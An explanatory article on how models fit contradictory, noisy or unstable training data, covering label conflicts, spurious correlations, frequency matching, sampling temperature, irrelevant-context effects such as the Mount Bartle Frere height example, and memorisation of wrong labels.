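# Contradictory and unstable patterns in training data: how models fit them and how this shows in their behaviour

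## What counts as a contradictory or unstable pattern in training data?

A machine-learning model learns from training examples that each pair an input with a recorded answer, such as an X-ray with a diagnosis. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the answer is the word that came next. Training collections are often too large to check by hand, and some examples in them contradict each other, meaning that they give incompatible answers to the same or nearly the same input. Other examples follow an unstable pattern, which holds in only part of the data or only for a time.

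### How a model fits its examples

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a measure of its error. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer. If the recorded answer is "gull" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss on that example is about 0.1. The loss is about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 at 0.01, so a confident miss adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one. The loss is calculated against the recorded answer regardless of whether that answer is true or why somebody recorded it.

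A model can lower its training loss by learning a rule that many examples share, such as that gulls have webbed feet, which also helps it recognise gulls in new photographs. It can also memorise a single photograph by fitting details peculiar to it, such as an odd cloud behind the gull, but this doesn't help with new ones. Overfitting is a close fit to the training examples that doesn't carry over to new inputs. Researchers check for it with a test set held back from training.

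A model can score much higher on test examples copied from its training data than on new ones. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) audited the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 datasets for classifying series of measurements such as heartbeats or power use. In the archive's Crop dataset, 2,753 of the 16,800 test series are exact copies of training series. Accuracy was 99.2% on the copies and 72.2% on the rest. Recall of the training answers probably explains most of this gap, though some of it may arise because the repeated series are also easier to classify.

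### Kinds of contradiction

The simplest contradiction is one input with two different labels. In ElectricDevices, another dataset in the archive, Swelam and colleagues found 54 groups of identical series with conflicting labels. Most of these repeated series are days on which the reading takes only two values, on and off, and several appliances could produce the same record. In *CÆNL*, Alqithami (2026) found 51 pairs of byte-identical files among the training images of ImageNet-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes. In 43 of those pairs the two copies have different labels, so a classifier that gives one answer per input must get one copy wrong.

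*R+R* (2025), a study of software vulnerability datasets, gives two reasons for such conflicts. The labels may overlap, so that more than one fits, or at most one of them is right. MaleX, a dataset of computer programs, has both problems, according to *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026). Five malware families each appear as two classes whose names differ only in a suffix, so both names could fit the same program. Another 19 programs appear as both malware and benign, so one label must be wrong. The matching files alone don't show which reason applies to the ImageNet pairs.

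Inputs can also be nearly identical but have conflicting labels. Suppose a photographer takes two pictures of one bird a second apart, and someone labels the first "gull" and the second "tern". The pictures differ in a few pixels, and a large enough network can use those pixels to fit both labels, which it couldn't do if the pictures were byte-identical. Such a pair is contradictory only if the difference between the inputs is irrelevant to the answer. "The bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe" differ by one word, but that word changes the meaning, so giving them opposite answers is not a contradiction.

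In text, contradictions often come from sources that disagree, as when two web pages give different heights for one mountain. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey, reports that 25% of unambiguous factual questions searched on Google returned conflicting evidence. Language models train on similar web pages, but search results are not a random sample of a training corpus, so the rate there could be quite different. Even Wikipedia contradicts itself in places. Other contradictions are only apparent. One page calls George Washington a president and another calls him a jazz trombonist, and both are right because the trombonist was a different man, born in 1907. A model has only the surrounding words to tell the two men apart.

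Facts that change over time also create contradictions. Older text names Andy Jassy as head of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing arm, and newer text names Matt Garman, who became its head in June 2024. Each statement was true at some time, but they contradict each other without their dates, and a page that mentions "the current CEO" may not include the date it was written.

The last kind comes from judges who prefer different responses. Developers train assistants partly on preference data, which records which of two responses a person or a model judged better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. The judges split between a 356-word response that went through the factors to consider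 and a 53-word response that said it depends on the person. Leaving aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference, judges disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because MultiPref's judges compared the responses directly, while HelpSteer2's scored each response from 1 to 5 and the researchers took the difference.

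### Disagreement that is not error

Perhaps nobody in the necklace case made a mistake. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, and preferred it to "disagreement", which implies that the views cannot all hold. Liu and Roth give the example of a customer's remark, "Had to remind him to toast the sandwich". Most annotators (the people who supply labels) marked its sentiment as negative and a minority as neutral, and either reading is defensible. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) lists causes of such variation, including ambiguity in the material, different but reasonable interpretations, and traits of the individual annotator. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reserves the term "annotation error" for labels given for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness or a misread instruction.

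*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* attributes under 25% of the conflicts in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to error. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of those conflicts by cause, and their error category covered 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. However, this category counts mistakes in the responses, which judges may have overlooked or weighed differently, rather than mistakes by the judges. One conflict could also have several causes, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they assigned them. The broad finding that taste and unclear prompts account for most of the conflicts still looks safe, since differences over length figured in 38% of the sampled conflicts in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2.

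A single person can label inconsistently too. In the image-labelling study from *The Confusion is Real* (2026), participants saw some pictures twice and gave a different label the second time in 17% of cases. When they looked back over 100 of their own answers, they found at most two accidental slips. Carelessness would therefore explain only a small part of the 17%, and the study attributes the rest to ambiguous pictures.

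*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what annotators believe the right answer is from how reliably they express that belief. Two labels may conflict because of either or both, and the labels alone do not show how much each contributes. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tries to separate the two in a task where people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators gave a reason for each label, and a later validation round checked whether the reasons were sound.

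How to handle conflicting labels depends on the task. *R+R* treats them all, whatever their cause, as unfit for a system that must find the one correct class of a vulnerability. For sentiment or preferences, the same policy would discard evidence of how people differ. But cross-entropy loss is the same for a careless label as for a carefully chosen one.

### Patterns that hold only in part of the data

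A pattern can be unstable even when no labels contradict each other. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on different backgrounds. In the training set, 90% of waterbirds appeared over water and 90% of landbirds over land. The researchers reversed those proportions in the test set. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 91% on held-out pictures with the original proportions and 66% on the reversed ones. A model trained on evenly mixed backgrounds reached 90%, so the birds themselves were recognisable enough.

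The same team mixed chest X-rays from two collections, so that 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one and 90% of the healthy cases from the other. When they reversed the proportions, accuracy fell from 89% to 37%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

A third experiment used coloured images of the digits 0 and 1. In the training data, the colour matched the recorded label 90% of the time, while the digit's shape matched it only 75% of the time. The model scored 90% on similar data and 10% once the colours switched, the same scores a model using colour alone would get. Colour was the better predictor in the training data, so relying on it gave a lower loss. Puli and colleagues call such relationships spurious correlations and define them as "prone to change between training and test distributions". A single dataset can't show that a relationship will change, so identifying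 a spurious correlation takes a second dataset or outside knowledge.

A few exceptions to an unstable pattern can greatly affect a model's accuracy. The original version of the bird dataset has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports that an ordinary classifier trained on it reached 93.6% accuracy overall, but 74.9% in the worst of the four groups. Leaving out the 240 exceptions, 5% of the pictures, lowered accuracy in the worst group to 33.4%. Each exception is correctly labelled and contradicts no other picture, only the rule that the background matches the bird. Newer general-purpose models can show a similar gap. Qwen3-VL, a 2025 model that handles both images and text, reached 86.5% overall and 70.6%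 in its worst group, even when prompted to disregard the background.

Patterns can fail over time as well as from place to place. Puli and colleagues give the example of film reviews, where a director's name is associated with praise while that director's films are popular. A model that learned this association would misjudge reviews from a period when the films were less popular.

### Three things called unstable

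Researchers also call training runs and model answers "unstable". A training run is unstable when, for example, its loss suddenly jumps above its recent level (a loss spike). A model's answers are unstable, or inconsistent, when it gives incompatible answers to the same question across repetitions, rewordings or contexts.

None of these follows from another by definition. Puli and colleagues trained each of their models ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as its initial weights. On the coloured digits with reversed colours, average accuracy was 10% and the standard error rounded to zero. The runs consistently relied on the same unstable pattern, so in that sense the training was very stable, although models with equal accuracy may still err on different pictures. A language model's answers can also vary for a reason unrelated to its data.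 Most chat software picks each word partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature, so the same question can get two different replies. Experiments are needed to determine whether contradictory examples disturb a training run, and whether a disturbed run leads to inconsistent answers.

### Conflict in memory and conflict with a prompt

A language model has an intra-memory conflict when its weights store incompatible facts about one subject. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created such conflicts deliberately in *Where Knowledge Collides*. They generated biographies of invented people, gave 1,000 of these people a second biography that differed in one fact, such as the university, and trained models on the whole set. A prompt like "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" then had two completions in the training data, and nothing in the prompt favoured either one.

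A context-memory conflict arises later, when the model is in use. For example, a model whose training text named only Jassy as head of Amazon Web Services might be given a prompt with a news article that names Garman. The article conflicts with what the model learned, even though the training data contained no contradiction. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this case from conflict within the weights and from conflict between two documents in the same prompt. The practical problem is also different, because cleaning up the training data would not settle whether the model should follow the article or its weights. Pham and colleagues add that context-memory conflict can be partly controlled by adding more context.

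Published definitions of intra-memory conflict tend to combine the contradiction stored in a model with the inconsistent answers it causes. *Memory vs. Context?*, for instance, describes inconsistent knowledge that appears as different answers to differently phrased questions. But Pham and colleagues themselves list random sampling and the side effects of editing a model's facts after training among the causes. Two different answers from one model are therefore weak evidence, on their own, that its training data contained two different facts.

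## What does a model learn when one question has two answers in its data?

When training data contain two answers to one question, the model that minimises cross-entropy loss gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the examples. This is why one model can give both answers, and why an irrelevant detail in a prompt can change which one it gives.

### The best fit to conflicting answers

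Suppose the same stretch of text occurs four times in the training data, followed three times by answer A and once by answer B. Let q be the probability that the model gives to A, and let the remaining 1 − q go to B. The input is identical each time, so the model has to use one value of q for all four examples. Its total loss on them is

−3 ln q − ln(1 − q).

Raising q lowers the first term and raises the second. The two effects balance where 3/q = 1/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.75. With k1 examples of A and k2 of B, the same steps give q = k1/(k1 + k2).

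At q = 0.75, the lowest average loss that any choice of weights can achieve is about 0.56 nats per example (a nat is the unit of loss when using the natural logarithm). A model that gave both answers a probability of 0.5 would have an average loss of 0.69. One that gave A a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of 1.16, because its loss on the single B example would be 4.6.

Language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many different tokens can follow the same context. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example of "She is excellent at her role as a", which could continue with "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother". Thrampoulidis splits the loss into two parts. The first is the entropy of the data, which depends only on how mixed the recorded answers are. The second is the Kullback–Leibler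 divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the recorded frequencies and is zero only when they match. If 75% of the recorded answers are A, the other 25% are B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.56 nats and the divergence is 0.60 nats.

The entropy is zero when every input has one recorded answer, as in most image classification, and the loss can then get very close to zero. Alqithami found exceptions in ImageNet-100, where some byte-identical pictures have different labels. A classifier does best on such a pair by giving each label a probability of 0.5, and its average loss on the pair can't fall below 0.69.

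A real model may miss this target if it lacks the capacity to give each context its own probabilities or the training to reach them. Pages about one mountain also rarely use the same sentence, so a language model has to carry frequencies over from one phrasing to another, and each phrasing can have its own mix of answers. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) nevertheless predicts that facts that change over time will leave several competing answers in a model's output. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) uses exact frequency matching as a baseline for experiments. If each problem occurs once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, a model that only matched frequencies would score exactly 50%.

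### Why this is not yet overfitting

If three-quarters of new pages give answer A and the rest give a different answer, a model gets the lowest average loss by giving A a probability of 0.75. A model that was nearly certain of A would have a higher average loss, even if A were true. In that case, the best-fitting model gives a false answer 25% of the time. Likewise, if outdated pages outnumber current ones by three to one, the best fit gives the outdated answer a probability of 0.75.

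Four examples are too few to show how often each answer appears on the web, though. If the web were evenly divided, there would still be a 50% chance that four randomly chosen pages split three to one in favour of one answer or the other. A model that matched this split would have a loss of 0.84 on new pages, compared with 0.69 for a model that matched the even split. This is mild overfitting, and it shrinks as the number of examples grows. Memorising individual pages, for example by their misspellings, is a more serious form.

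### Sampling and temperature

At temperature 1, chat software samples each answer with the probability the model assigns it. If those probabilities are 75% and 25%, the probability that two separate replies to the same prompt disagree is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%.

Before the software draws an answer, a temperature of T raises the odds between two answers to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, and A's share rises to 90%. At zero, the software always picks the most likely answer.

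| Temperature | Replies that give A | Chance that two replies disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 46% |
| 1 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 18% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes replies more consistent, but it doesn't change the weights, so the model has still learned both answers. It also favours the more probable answer, whether or not that answer is true. If B, the less probable answer, were true, the error rate would rise from 75% to 100% as the temperature fell from 1 to 0.

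Asking a model the same question repeatedly at temperature 1 can reveal the second answer, but a rarer answer takes more replies to find. If the second answer has a 25% chance of appearing in each reply, there is a 94% chance of seeing it at least once in ten replies. If it has a 0.7% chance, it takes about 100 replies to have an even chance of seeing it.

### How context tips the balance

The effect of a prompt is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. If the model gives answer A a probability of 75% and answer B 25%, the log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.1. Log-odds equal the difference between the model's logits for the two answers, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. A cue in the prompt that favours B subtracts from this difference. A cue that subtracts 1.1 makes the answers equally likely, and a stronger one makes B more likely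 than A. A cue that subtracts 2, for example, lowers the probability of A from 75% to 29%, and at temperature zero it would switch every reply from A to B.

An answer is much harder to overturn when no other answer has a substantial probability. If B had started at one in a million, the log-odds in favour of A would have been 13.8, and the same cue would have raised B to only about seven in a million. Contradictory data therefore make a model easier to sway towards the other answer in the data.

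Several cues can add up. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats examples in a prompt as evidence that adds to a model's initial log-odds, with each example adding less than the last. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) gives a formula for how many examples it takes to change which answer is more likely. If B starts with negative log-odds of b and N examples add γN^(1−α), B becomes as likely as the other answer at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). With b at −1.1 and γ at 0.5, the third example would make B more likely if every example counted in full (α = 0), and the fifth would if α were 0.5. Both papers concern patterns that a model picks up from examples in its prompt, so applying the formula to conflicting facts is an extrapolation.

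### The height of Mount Bartle Frere

Mount Bartle Frere is the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia. Older sources put its height at 1,622 metres. In July 2016 surveyors measured its south peak by GPS. The Queensland Department of Resources' *Survey Control Mark Report* (2024) lists the height as 1,611.204 metres. Years after the survey, some websites, including government ones, still gave the old figure.

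Around January 2025, a blogger tested how several now-old models completed the words "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is". Both heights begin with "1,", so the answer depended on whether the next token was "611" or "622". OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct gave "611" a probability of 75.29% and "622" a probability of 23.68%, close to the 3 to 1 odds in the example above. This is good evidence that the model had learned both heights. OpenAI hasn't published the training data, so the result doesn't establish that pages giving the first height outnumbered pages giving the second by 3 to 1.

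The newer GPT-4o gave 1,611 a probability of 99.3% and 1,622 a probability of 0.7%. When the blogger then asked it 500 times at temperature 1, it gave the correct height 494 times and the old one six times. At 0.7%, we would expect the old height three or four times, so the difference is well within chance.

Next the blogger put the irrelevant sentence "There is $1,622 in my bank account." before the question. The probability of the correct height fell to 32.1%, and that of the old one rose to 67.9%. The log-odds of the correct answer fell from about 5.0 to −0.7, a shift of 5.7 nats, or about 300-fold in the odds. ChatGPT, given the same prompt, answered 1,622 metres and remarked that the bank balance and the mountain's height matched perfectly. A lower temperature would have made the error more likely here, raising the old height's share to 82% at 0.5 and to 100% at zero.

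The blogger expected that a balance of 100,000 dollars would not make the model give the mountain's height as 100,000 metres, because it had never learned such a height. This expectation fits the log-odds account, but the blogger did not report testing it. The bank balance did not change the answer of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which even identified 1,622 as an older figure. But when the blogger asked for a table of the Australian states with their areas and maximum elevations, Gemini and several other models gave 1,622. Perhaps published tables of this kind carry the old figure more often than articles about the mountain do.

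A more recent case, not designed as a test, comes from Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMpedia* (2026), in which language models wrote more than a million encyclopedia articles from memory at temperature zero. Two of the articles are about this mountain. *Mount Bartle Frere* gives its height as 1,622 metres, and *Bartle Frere* gives 1,611. The second article lists OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as its writer. The first lists no model, but GPT-5-mini wrote about 80% of the collection. If it wrote both, random sampling can't explain the difference, and the likely cause is the change of title or something else in the prompt.

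### Controlled tests of irrelevant context

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of irrelevant context across many facts in GPT-2 XL and four of Meta's Llama models. They placed a sentence or a single random word before a question. For example, putting "Japan is in Asia" before a question about which continent Greece is in raised the probability the models gave to "Asia". Tokens from the context became more probable even when they were random words, often by a factor of 10 to 100 (roughly 2.3 to 4.6 nats).

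Most of these tokens started with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, so many of them remained unlikely. Answer B in the 3 to 1 example starts much higher, at 25%, and a tenfold increase in its odds would raise it to 77%.

The bank balance had a larger effect than is typical in these experiments, perhaps partly because "1," comes before "622" in both the balance and the answer. When the beginning of a sequence is repeated, language models tend to continue it as it continued the first time. Niu and colleagues distinguish this copying from the effect they measured, which needs no repeated beginning. Both may have contributed to the result.

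*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) describes the closest controlled counterpart to the bank balance. Four open models answered 100 questions with numerical answers, each with nine options. Before each question came a sentence about a slot machine, containing a number that matched one of the wrong options. In the control version, a string of Xs replaced the number. The number moved the log-odds between the correct answer and the matching wrong one towards the wrong one by an average of 0.12 to 7.10 nats, depending on the model and on whether the number was low or high. A shift of 5.7 nats is therefore large but within the range of these averages.

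This experiment can't show that contradictory data make a model more susceptible, because the slot-machine numbers were not rival answers from the training data. Owusu and colleagues cite an earlier study by two of them in which models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were right, while confident models could resist even when they were wrong. The log-odds account predicts this pattern, but a model can lack confidence for reasons other than contradictory data, such as having seen a fact only once.

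Larger models are only somewhat more resistant to repeating opinions from the prompt. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, studied how whole sentences in the prompt affect 26 models. In the Qwen3 family, repeating an opinion from the prompt became more likely by 3.91 nats per token in the smallest model and by 3.35 in one about 50 times larger. For false factual statements, the effect grew slightly with size. Such statements can also sharply reduce accuracy. When a sentence like "Tokyo is part of France" came before a question about Tokyo's country, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.4% to 22.4%.

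### What later training and reasoning change

After a model has learned from raw text, developers often train it further with rewards for preferred responses, which favours a different solution from cross-entropy. Suppose answer A earns a reward of 1 in 75% of cases, and answer B earns it in the other 25%. A model that gives A with probability q then earns 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) on average, which equals 0.25 + 0.5q and is highest at q = 1. The best strategy is therefore to give A every time, and users would no longer see B even if the weights still held it.

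*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports a change consistent with this. Base models, which have had no such later training, were well calibrated, so answers they gave about 75% of the time were right about 75% of the time. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, systematically broke this match. Some of GPT-4o's 99.3% may come from such training, but newer web pages with the corrected height could also explain it.

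It is less clear whether later training protects a model from irrelevant context. Liu and Chu found that instruction tuning cut the average loss of accuracy by 40% to 70% in three model families, but Owusu and colleagues found larger log-odds shifts in the instruction-tuned versions of both families they tested. The results may differ partly because log-odds that start very high can shift a long way without changing the model's answer. However, the tuned Qwen model's numerical estimates also moved further than those of its base version, so this can't be the whole explanation.

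A model that reasons in writing before it answers adds text to its own context, and that text can make either height more likely. Mentioning the 2016 survey would favour 1,611, and mentioning 1,622 early on would favour that older figure. In the blogger's test, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 still gave 1,622 some of the time, but noted that some sources give 1,611. It also wrote that the Queensland Government officially recognised 1,622, although the state's own survey record gives the lower height.

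*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that reasoning reduced the influence of irrelevant numbers more than the other remedies it tested, but did not remove it. Reasoning also breaks calibration, according to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. The paper's explanation is that a base model is calibrated when it can easily predict its own mix of answers before it starts to write, which is difficult when the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't yet written. How often an assistant gives an answer is therefore a poor guide to how often that answer occurred in its training data.

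## How does a model memorise examples that contradict the rest?

When two examples have the same input but different answers, a model has to split its probability between the answers. If the inputs differ at all, even in a detail irrelevant to the answer, a large enough model can fit both answers by weighting that detail heavily. This usually happens late in training, after the model has learned the patterns that most examples share. Such a fit often lowers average accuracy only slightly, but it makes the model sensitive to small changes in its input.

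### Two nearly identical inputs

Suppose again that someone labels one picture of a bird "gull" and another picture of the same bird "tern", and that two numbers represent each picture. The first number describes the bird and is 1 for both pictures. The second describes an irrelevant detail, such as the brightness of one corner, and is 0.1 for the picture labelled "gull" and −0.1 for the one labelled "tern". A linear classifier multiplies these numbers by the weights w1 and w2 and adds the results to get a score. It outputs "gull" if the score is positive and "tern" if negative.

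Let the classifier fit both labels with a margin of 1, so that the gull picture scores at least 1 and the tern picture at most −1:

w1 + 0.1 w2 ≥ 1

w1 − 0.1 w2 ≤ −1

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.2 w2 ≥ 2, so w2 must be at least 10. If w2 is exactly 10, w1 must be 0, and the bird no longer affects the answer. With these weights, a third picture with a corner brightness of 0.03 scores 0.3, and the model classifies it as a gull. If the corner darkens by 0.06, the score falls to −0.3 and the model classifies the same bird as a tern.

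The closer the two inputs are, the more sensitive the classifier becomes. If the details were 0.01 and −0.01, w2 would have to be at least 100. If they were equal, no weight would separate the pictures.

A large weight on the detail gives a lower cross-entropy loss. If the score is the log-odds of "gull", the average loss on the two pictures is at least 0.69 with no weight on the detail, 0.31 with a weight of 10, and about 0.00005 with a weight of 100. Splitting the probability is therefore the best fit only if the model has no detail that distinguishes the two inputs.

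### Why shared patterns usually come first

A model might be trained on ten pictures of similar birds, nine labelled "gull" and one labelled "tern". The feature they share has a value of 1 in all ten. The tern picture also has a detail that the others lack, with a value of 0.1. At each training step, each example pushes a feature's weight by an amount proportional to the model's error on that example times the feature's value in that example.

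If all weights start at zero, the model gives every label a probability of 0.5, so every error is 0.5. The nine gull pictures push the shared weight up by 4.5 and the tern picture pushes it down by 0.5, for a net push of 4. The push on the weight for the tern picture's own detail is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, so the shared weight grows 80 times faster at first.

The push on the shared weight falls to zero when the model gives "gull" a probability of 0.9, which matches the frequency of that label, because nine errors of 0.1 then balance one error of 0.9. But the large error on the tern picture still pushes on the weight for that picture's own detail, and no other picture offsets this push. That weight keeps growing until the model fits the tern label too.

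In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary networks can fit an entire training set even when its labels are random. The same year, Arpit and colleagues found that networks first learn simple patterns from the clean examples and only later fit the noisy ones. In 2020, Sheng Liu and colleagues used this early learning to keep networks from memorising wrong labels. *ChronoSelect* (2025), which proposes a method for training on noisy labels, briefly reviews this history.

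In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) describe a small language model that learned to add before it memorised wrong answers. They trained it on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By about step 4,000, the model predicted the correct first digit for nearly all of the corrupted sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000, this accuracy began to fall as the model started to reproduce the wrong answers. By the end of training, it had memorised nearly all of them and was still almost perfect on new sums.

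Memorised individual labels don't carry over to new inputs, but a pattern in the label errors can. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained small networks on handwritten digits with randomly changed labels. Their measure of memorised noise rose on the training images as the networks fitted more wrong labels, but stayed near zero on held-out images with freshly drawn noisy labels. When they replaced every training label with a random wrong one, accuracy on test images fell to 0.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The networks probably learned the pattern in these labels, since a picture of a 7 could have any label except 7.

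The usual order can reverse. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that, on arithmetic tasks, models fitted noisy labels before clean ones. These experiments used full-batch training, in which every update uses all the examples. The paper attributes the reversal to the larger effect per example that a noisy label can have in this setting. Similarly, in the bird example, the error on the tern picture grows to nine times the error on each gull picture. Du and colleagues mention another exception, grokking, in which a model memorises heavily and finds the general rule only much later.

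### Noise in language-model fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adapts a trained language model to a particular task by training it on further examples. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three kinds of noise in such examples. Label noise replaced the recorded answer with a wrong one, typing noise changed single characters in about 10% of an input's words, and grammatical noise introduced errors such as "a apple". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B, which are small or old models by 2026 standards, to judge the sentiment of reviews, answer questions about a passage, and translate from English to French.

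Accuracy on the sentiment task, tested on clean reviews, was as follows.

| Model | No noise | 20% label noise | 30% label noise | 40% label noise | 40% typing noise | 40% grammatical noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 94.1% | 93.8% |

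Label noise did by far the most damage. Typing and grammatical errors barely affected accuracy, probably because a misspelt review with the right label doesn't contradict the other reviews. Some of the scores look unreliable, though. Llama-2's accuracy was higher with 30% label noise than with none, and on question answering its score fell from 85.7 to 52.2 at 30% noise but rose to 73.9 at 40%.

Qwen2's fall to 57.7% must have a cause other than matching the frequencies of the labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, the correct label is still more likely, and the researchers tested the models at temperature zero, so a model that matched the frequencies would still choose the correct label. Perhaps Qwen2 memorised individual flipped reviews in a way that affected similar ones, or perhaps the shared pattern was too weak to learn well from the noisy labels. The scores come from the end of training,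 so we can't use them to tell these explanations apart.

A language model's learning may plateau before it memorises noisy labels. Tänzer and colleagues (2022), cited in the study, fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on such labels and distinguished phases of fitting, settling and memorisation. The study also cites Kim and colleagues (2024), who found that methods that train only a small number of weights resist label noise better, and attributed this to their limited capacity to memorise. But when the study compared the two approaches on GPT-2 with 40% label noise, such a method reached 73.9%, slightly below the 75.5% from training all the weights.

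### What early stopping does

If a model learns the shared pattern first, stopping training early can preserve that pattern before the model memorises the contradicting examples. In Du and colleagues' addition task, a model saved between steps 4,000 and 5,000 would have answered nearly all sums correctly, including those with wrong answers in the training data. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found a similar period in a simple image task. After 20 iterations, their network had fitted the clean examples but not the mislabelled ones. By iteration 160 it had fitted both, and small changes to an image could mislead it much more often than before.

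It can be hard to tell when to stop training before a model memorises wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes tested a rule that stops training when the model's predictions reach, on average, a particular level of confidence between an even guess and certainty. The rule did about as well as established ones when up to 40% of labels were wrong, but lost much more accuracy at 60% and above. At those rates, it stopped training only after memorisation had begun.

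Early stopping can also prevent a model from learning correct but unusual examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard measure of memorisation, Feldman's memorisation score. This is the probability that a model predicts an example's recorded label after training on that example, minus the probability after training on the same data without it. If the probabilities were 98% and 3%, the score would be 0.95. Both a cat mislabelled as a dog and a correctly labelled dog of a rare breed can score this high. Li and colleagues argue that current methods often treat the two alike, although memorising the rare dog helps a model recognise others like it. Methods that use loss histories to find wrong labels have the same problem.

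Early stopping is of little help if the pattern that the model learns first is itself unstable.

### Shortcuts with memorised exceptions

A model can reach zero training error by combining a shortcut with memorised exceptions. Suppose it has to tell cows from camels, and 90% of the training pictures show cows on grass or camels on sand. It can classify those pictures by their background and memorise each of the others by details unique to it. The model will then do badly on any set of pictures where backgrounds and animals match less often, despite its perfect training accuracy.

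Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that larger models can do worse on rare groups that contradict a shortcut. In one task, models had to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Few of the men were blond, so gender could serve as a shortcut. The researchers gave the rarer groups extra weight so that each group counted equally in training. The smallest network had an error of 25.6% in its worst group. The larger networks had no training errors and a lower average test error, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. On the waterbird pictures, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model large enough to fit every training picture did better than 42.4%.

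Sagawa and colleagues argue that large models tend towards solutions that require memorising fewer examples. In Puli and colleagues' coloured digits, for example, a model that uses colour has to memorise 10% of the examples, and one that uses shape has to memorise 25%. Simulations supported this explanation. Larger models did worse on the worst group only when the shortcut held for a large enough majority and was informative enough compared with the true feature. When the researchers made the groups equal in size, the larger models did best. This suggests that discarding examples from the majority until the groups are balanced could help. A large model trained on a balanced subset, containing under 5% of the data, did about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

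In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) isolated the role of memorisation using a version of the cow and camel problem. The animal always determined the label, while the background matched the label 90% of the time but was easier to learn. When the inputs had no details unique to one example, the classifier relied on the background at first. It couldn't fit the exceptions that way, so with further training it switched to the animal and generalised well. When each input also had its own random details, the classifier used them to memorise the exceptions, and its training loss reached zero while it still relied on the background. They also proved that a linear model trained on inputs with such details classifies new ones by the background alone, if the background is a strong enough feature and there are enough random details.

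Stopping early would have made things worse in the first condition, because training would have ended while the classifier still relied on the background.

Bayat and colleagues conclude that a spurious correlation does most harm when the model also memorises. This depends on their assumption that the true feature predicts the label perfectly. In the coloured digits, shape doesn't predict the label perfectly, and even a model that couldn't memorise would do better in training by following colour, so preventing memorisation would not have solved the problem.

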